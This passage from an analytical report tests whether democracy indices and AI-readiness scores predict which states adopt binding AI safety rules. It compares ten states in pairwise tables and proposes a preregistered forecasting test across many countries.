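The link nearly disappears within countries. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues tested whether a rise in a country's readiness came before an improvement in its online services, using about 495 observations from 177 countries between 2019 and 2023. They found effects close to zero. They also looked at governance for up to three years before and after each country adopted its first AI strategy, and found small and uncertain effects.

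The test was weak because the UN publishes its online services index only every two years, and the researchers carried each value forward into the year between. A country's measured outcome could not change in those years, whatever happened to its readiness. Even so, readiness seems to have the same limitation as democracy scores. Both separate countries well, but there is little evidence that a change in either is followed by a change in how a country is governed.

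Countries with very different democracy scores can rank high on readiness. The United Arab Emirates and Estonia are both leaders, with LDIs of 0.08 and 0.84. Singapore ranks second with 82.0, behind the United States with 84.8, and China scores about 70, close to the top fifteen. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues cite the Emirates and Estonia as evidence that regime type does not drive their results, but two countries cannot establish that. China also loses points on the readiness index for limited openness in government, so the index partly measures the same things as democracy scores.

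The study's outcomes are measures of governance, not decisions about AI, so the study does not show whether a readier state is more likely to regulate developers, block chatbots or restrict exports. Capacity may matter most after a law passes, when the government needs engineers to inspect models and lawyers to bring cases against companies.

### Ten states compared

The table compares the measures for ten states: the seven that Microsoft found to have a model among the world's top 200, plus Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. The press-freedom scores come from the 2026 World Press Freedom Index, which mainly describes 2025. The Freedom in the World scores are for 2025 unless marked.

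| State | LDI, 2025 | Liberal component, 2025 | Freedom in the World | Press-freedom score | Binding safety rule on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.94 | 89 (2024) | 76.7 | Yes, through the EU |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 0.91 | 81 (2024) | 69.1 | Yes |
| Canada | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97 (2024) | 78.8 | No |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.90 | 96 | 62.9 | No |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 0.90 | 92 (2024) | 79.5 | No |
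| Israel | 0.59 | 0.85 | 73 (2024) | 46.5 | No |
| United States | 0.57 | 0.75 | 81 | 62.6 | No federal rule |
| India | 0.26 | 0.58 | 62 | 32.0 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.26 | 18 (2024) | 30.9 | No |
| China | 0.04 | 0.14 | 9 | 13.9 | No, mainly content rules |

Freedom House changed none of the six marked scores by more than two points in 2025, but South Korea overtook the United States that year. The American press-freedom score has also dropped from 65.5 in the previous edition. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the country now ranks 64th, between Botswana and Panama.

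A state counts as "yes" if a law puts an enforceable duty on developers to reduce the dangers of the most capable models. Japan, Canada, India and the Emirates count as "no". Japan's law has no penalties, Canada's bill failed, India's 2026 labelling rules apply to platforms rather than developers, and GIGA lists the Emirates among the governments that favour light regulation. The evidence is thinner for India and the Emirates than for the other states.

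Two states have a rule and eight do not, which gives 16 pairs of one state with a rule and one without. If democracy encourages safety rules, the state with the rule should have the higher score in each pair. A tie counts as half a correct pair, and a useless measure would get about eight pairs right. Two looser codings are also defensible. One adds China to the states with a rule because of its content and security rules, and the other adds the United States because of California's SB 53. Each gives 21 pairs, and a useless measure would get about 10½ right.

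| Measure | Strict coding, 16 pairs | China counted as "yes", 21 pairs | United States counted as "yes", 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal component | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| LDI | 15½ | 13½ | 16½ |
| EDI | 14½ | 12½ | 16½ |
| Press-freedom score | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Freedom in the World | 10 | 8 | 12 |

Under the strict coding, the liberal component orders every pair correctly, and the LDI falls short only because of a tie between South Korea and Canada. This is the best result for any democracy measure in the evidence on safety rules, and it favours a narrow component over the headline scores, but it is very fragile.

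Much of the ranking falls within V-Dem's margin of error. Only ten of the LDI's 16 pairs have a gap clearly larger than the uncertainty in the scores, and those ten compare France or South Korea with the United States, Israel, India, the Emirates or China. The LDI cannot reliably separate France and South Korea, which have a rule, from Canada and Japan, which do not, and it only just separates France from Britain. South Korea scores 0.01 above Britain and Japan on the liberal component.

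The timing is also wrong, because South Korea's National Assembly passed its law in December 2024 and V-Dem recorded the improvement in the country's democracy in 2025. In the series compiled by Pew Research Center, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan all had LDIs of 0.74 or 0.75 in 2024. South Korea's must have been lower than the 0.74 it later reached, so it would have trailed all four. With scores from the year of the vote, the LDI would be right for at most 12 of the 16 pairs.

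France's place in the table is also a choice, because the same EU law binds 26 other countries. Replacing France with Denmark would change nothing, but replacing it with Hungary, which has an LDI of 0.32, would cut the LDI's count from 15½ to 10½.

Testing many measures makes a perfect result more likely by luck. If democracy were irrelevant, a given measure would still rank the two states with a rule on top about one time in 45. V-Dem publishes six such indices for each country, and the Freedom House and press-freedom scores bring the total to eight. If the eight were unrelated, at least one would have a perfect record about one time in six. Two of them do. The other is V-Dem's deliberative component, which rates how far leaders justify their decisions and consult widely, and few people would have picked it in advance as the best guide to AI law.

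The rivals do less well on the strict coding, though some of them come close to the press-freedom score.

- EU membership gets 12 pairs right, because France beats all eight states without a rule and South Korea ties with them.
- A defence treaty with the United States also gets 12, if the United States counts as one of its own allies.
- AI readiness gets 10, but 17 of 21 if California's law counts, which equals the liberal component.
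- Having a model among the top 200 gets 5, if a domestic industry is supposed to discourage regulation. France and South Korea both have such models.

Ten cases chosen for their importance are enough to describe a pattern but not to prove one. Recoding China alone as "yes" cuts the LDI's share of correct pairs from 97 to 64 per cent, and recoding India or the Emirates instead would cut it to about 70 to 75 per cent.

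The same exercise would be nearly worthless for AI surveillance, because almost all ten governments use some form of it. If nine used it and one did not, all nine pairs would include that one country, and the count would show only whether it scored lower or higher than the others. Official policy on open weights varies just as little among the leading producers.

### A test that would settle more

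A better test would cover many more states and forecast decisions that vary between them, using only information available before those decisions were made. The outcomes would have to be more specific than "has AI surveillance" or "has an AI law".

| Choice | Outcomes to forecast | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A legal limit on live facial recognition by police; confirmed spying on critics | All states |
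| Safety regulation | An enforceable duty to reduce the dangers of advanced models, recorded separately from content rules | All states, with the EU as one |
| Openness | A nationwide block on a foreign chatbot; a public register of official algorithms | All states |
| Export controls | Whether a controlling state restricts a given destination | All destinations, separately for each controlling state |

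Laws and blocks are public, so evidence of them depends less on a free local press than evidence of spying does. For spying, researchers could give more weight to technical evidence from victims' phones, which foreign laboratories can examine.

The test should use the indices' unrevised scores, released before the period it covers. For example, V-Dem's March 2027 release could forecast decisions from April 2027 to March 2029. Each decision would be dated to the day a legislature or government adopted it. Registering the forecasts in advance would stop researchers from choosing a component after seeing which one fits.

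The simplest baseline is to predict that every state will keep its current policy. A stronger baseline would use income per person, population, military spending and, for chip exports, whether the state has a defence treaty with the United States. Researchers would then add a headline democracy score to the baseline and, in a separate model, just one of its components.

V-Dem covers 179 countries, so combining the 27 EU members into one case leaves 153. The EU's score could be the average of its members' scores, weighted by population. For matters that the EU leaves to its members, such as algorithm registers, each country would keep its own row. Researchers should also publish the results without the EU.

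Forecasts for later years are the main check. A second check would hold out all the countries in one region at a time, because neighbours copy each other's laws.

Even this test would detect only fairly strong effects. If 10 of the 153 cases adopted a binding safety rule, a useless measure would usually get between 31 and 69 per cent of pairs right by chance. With 30 adopters, the range would be 38 to 62 per cent. A measure that got 60 per cent right would fall within the range expected by chance in either case. A two-year period might produce only a handful of new laws, so researchers would need to repeat the forecasts with each new release of the scores.

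Choosing between a component and a headline score would be even harder, because the two agree about most countries. The states where they disagree are the informative ones. Singapore's government, for instance, scores well on rule of law and poorly on elections, so its decisions about AI would be better evidence of which of the two matters than another law in Denmark or another crackdown in Belarus.
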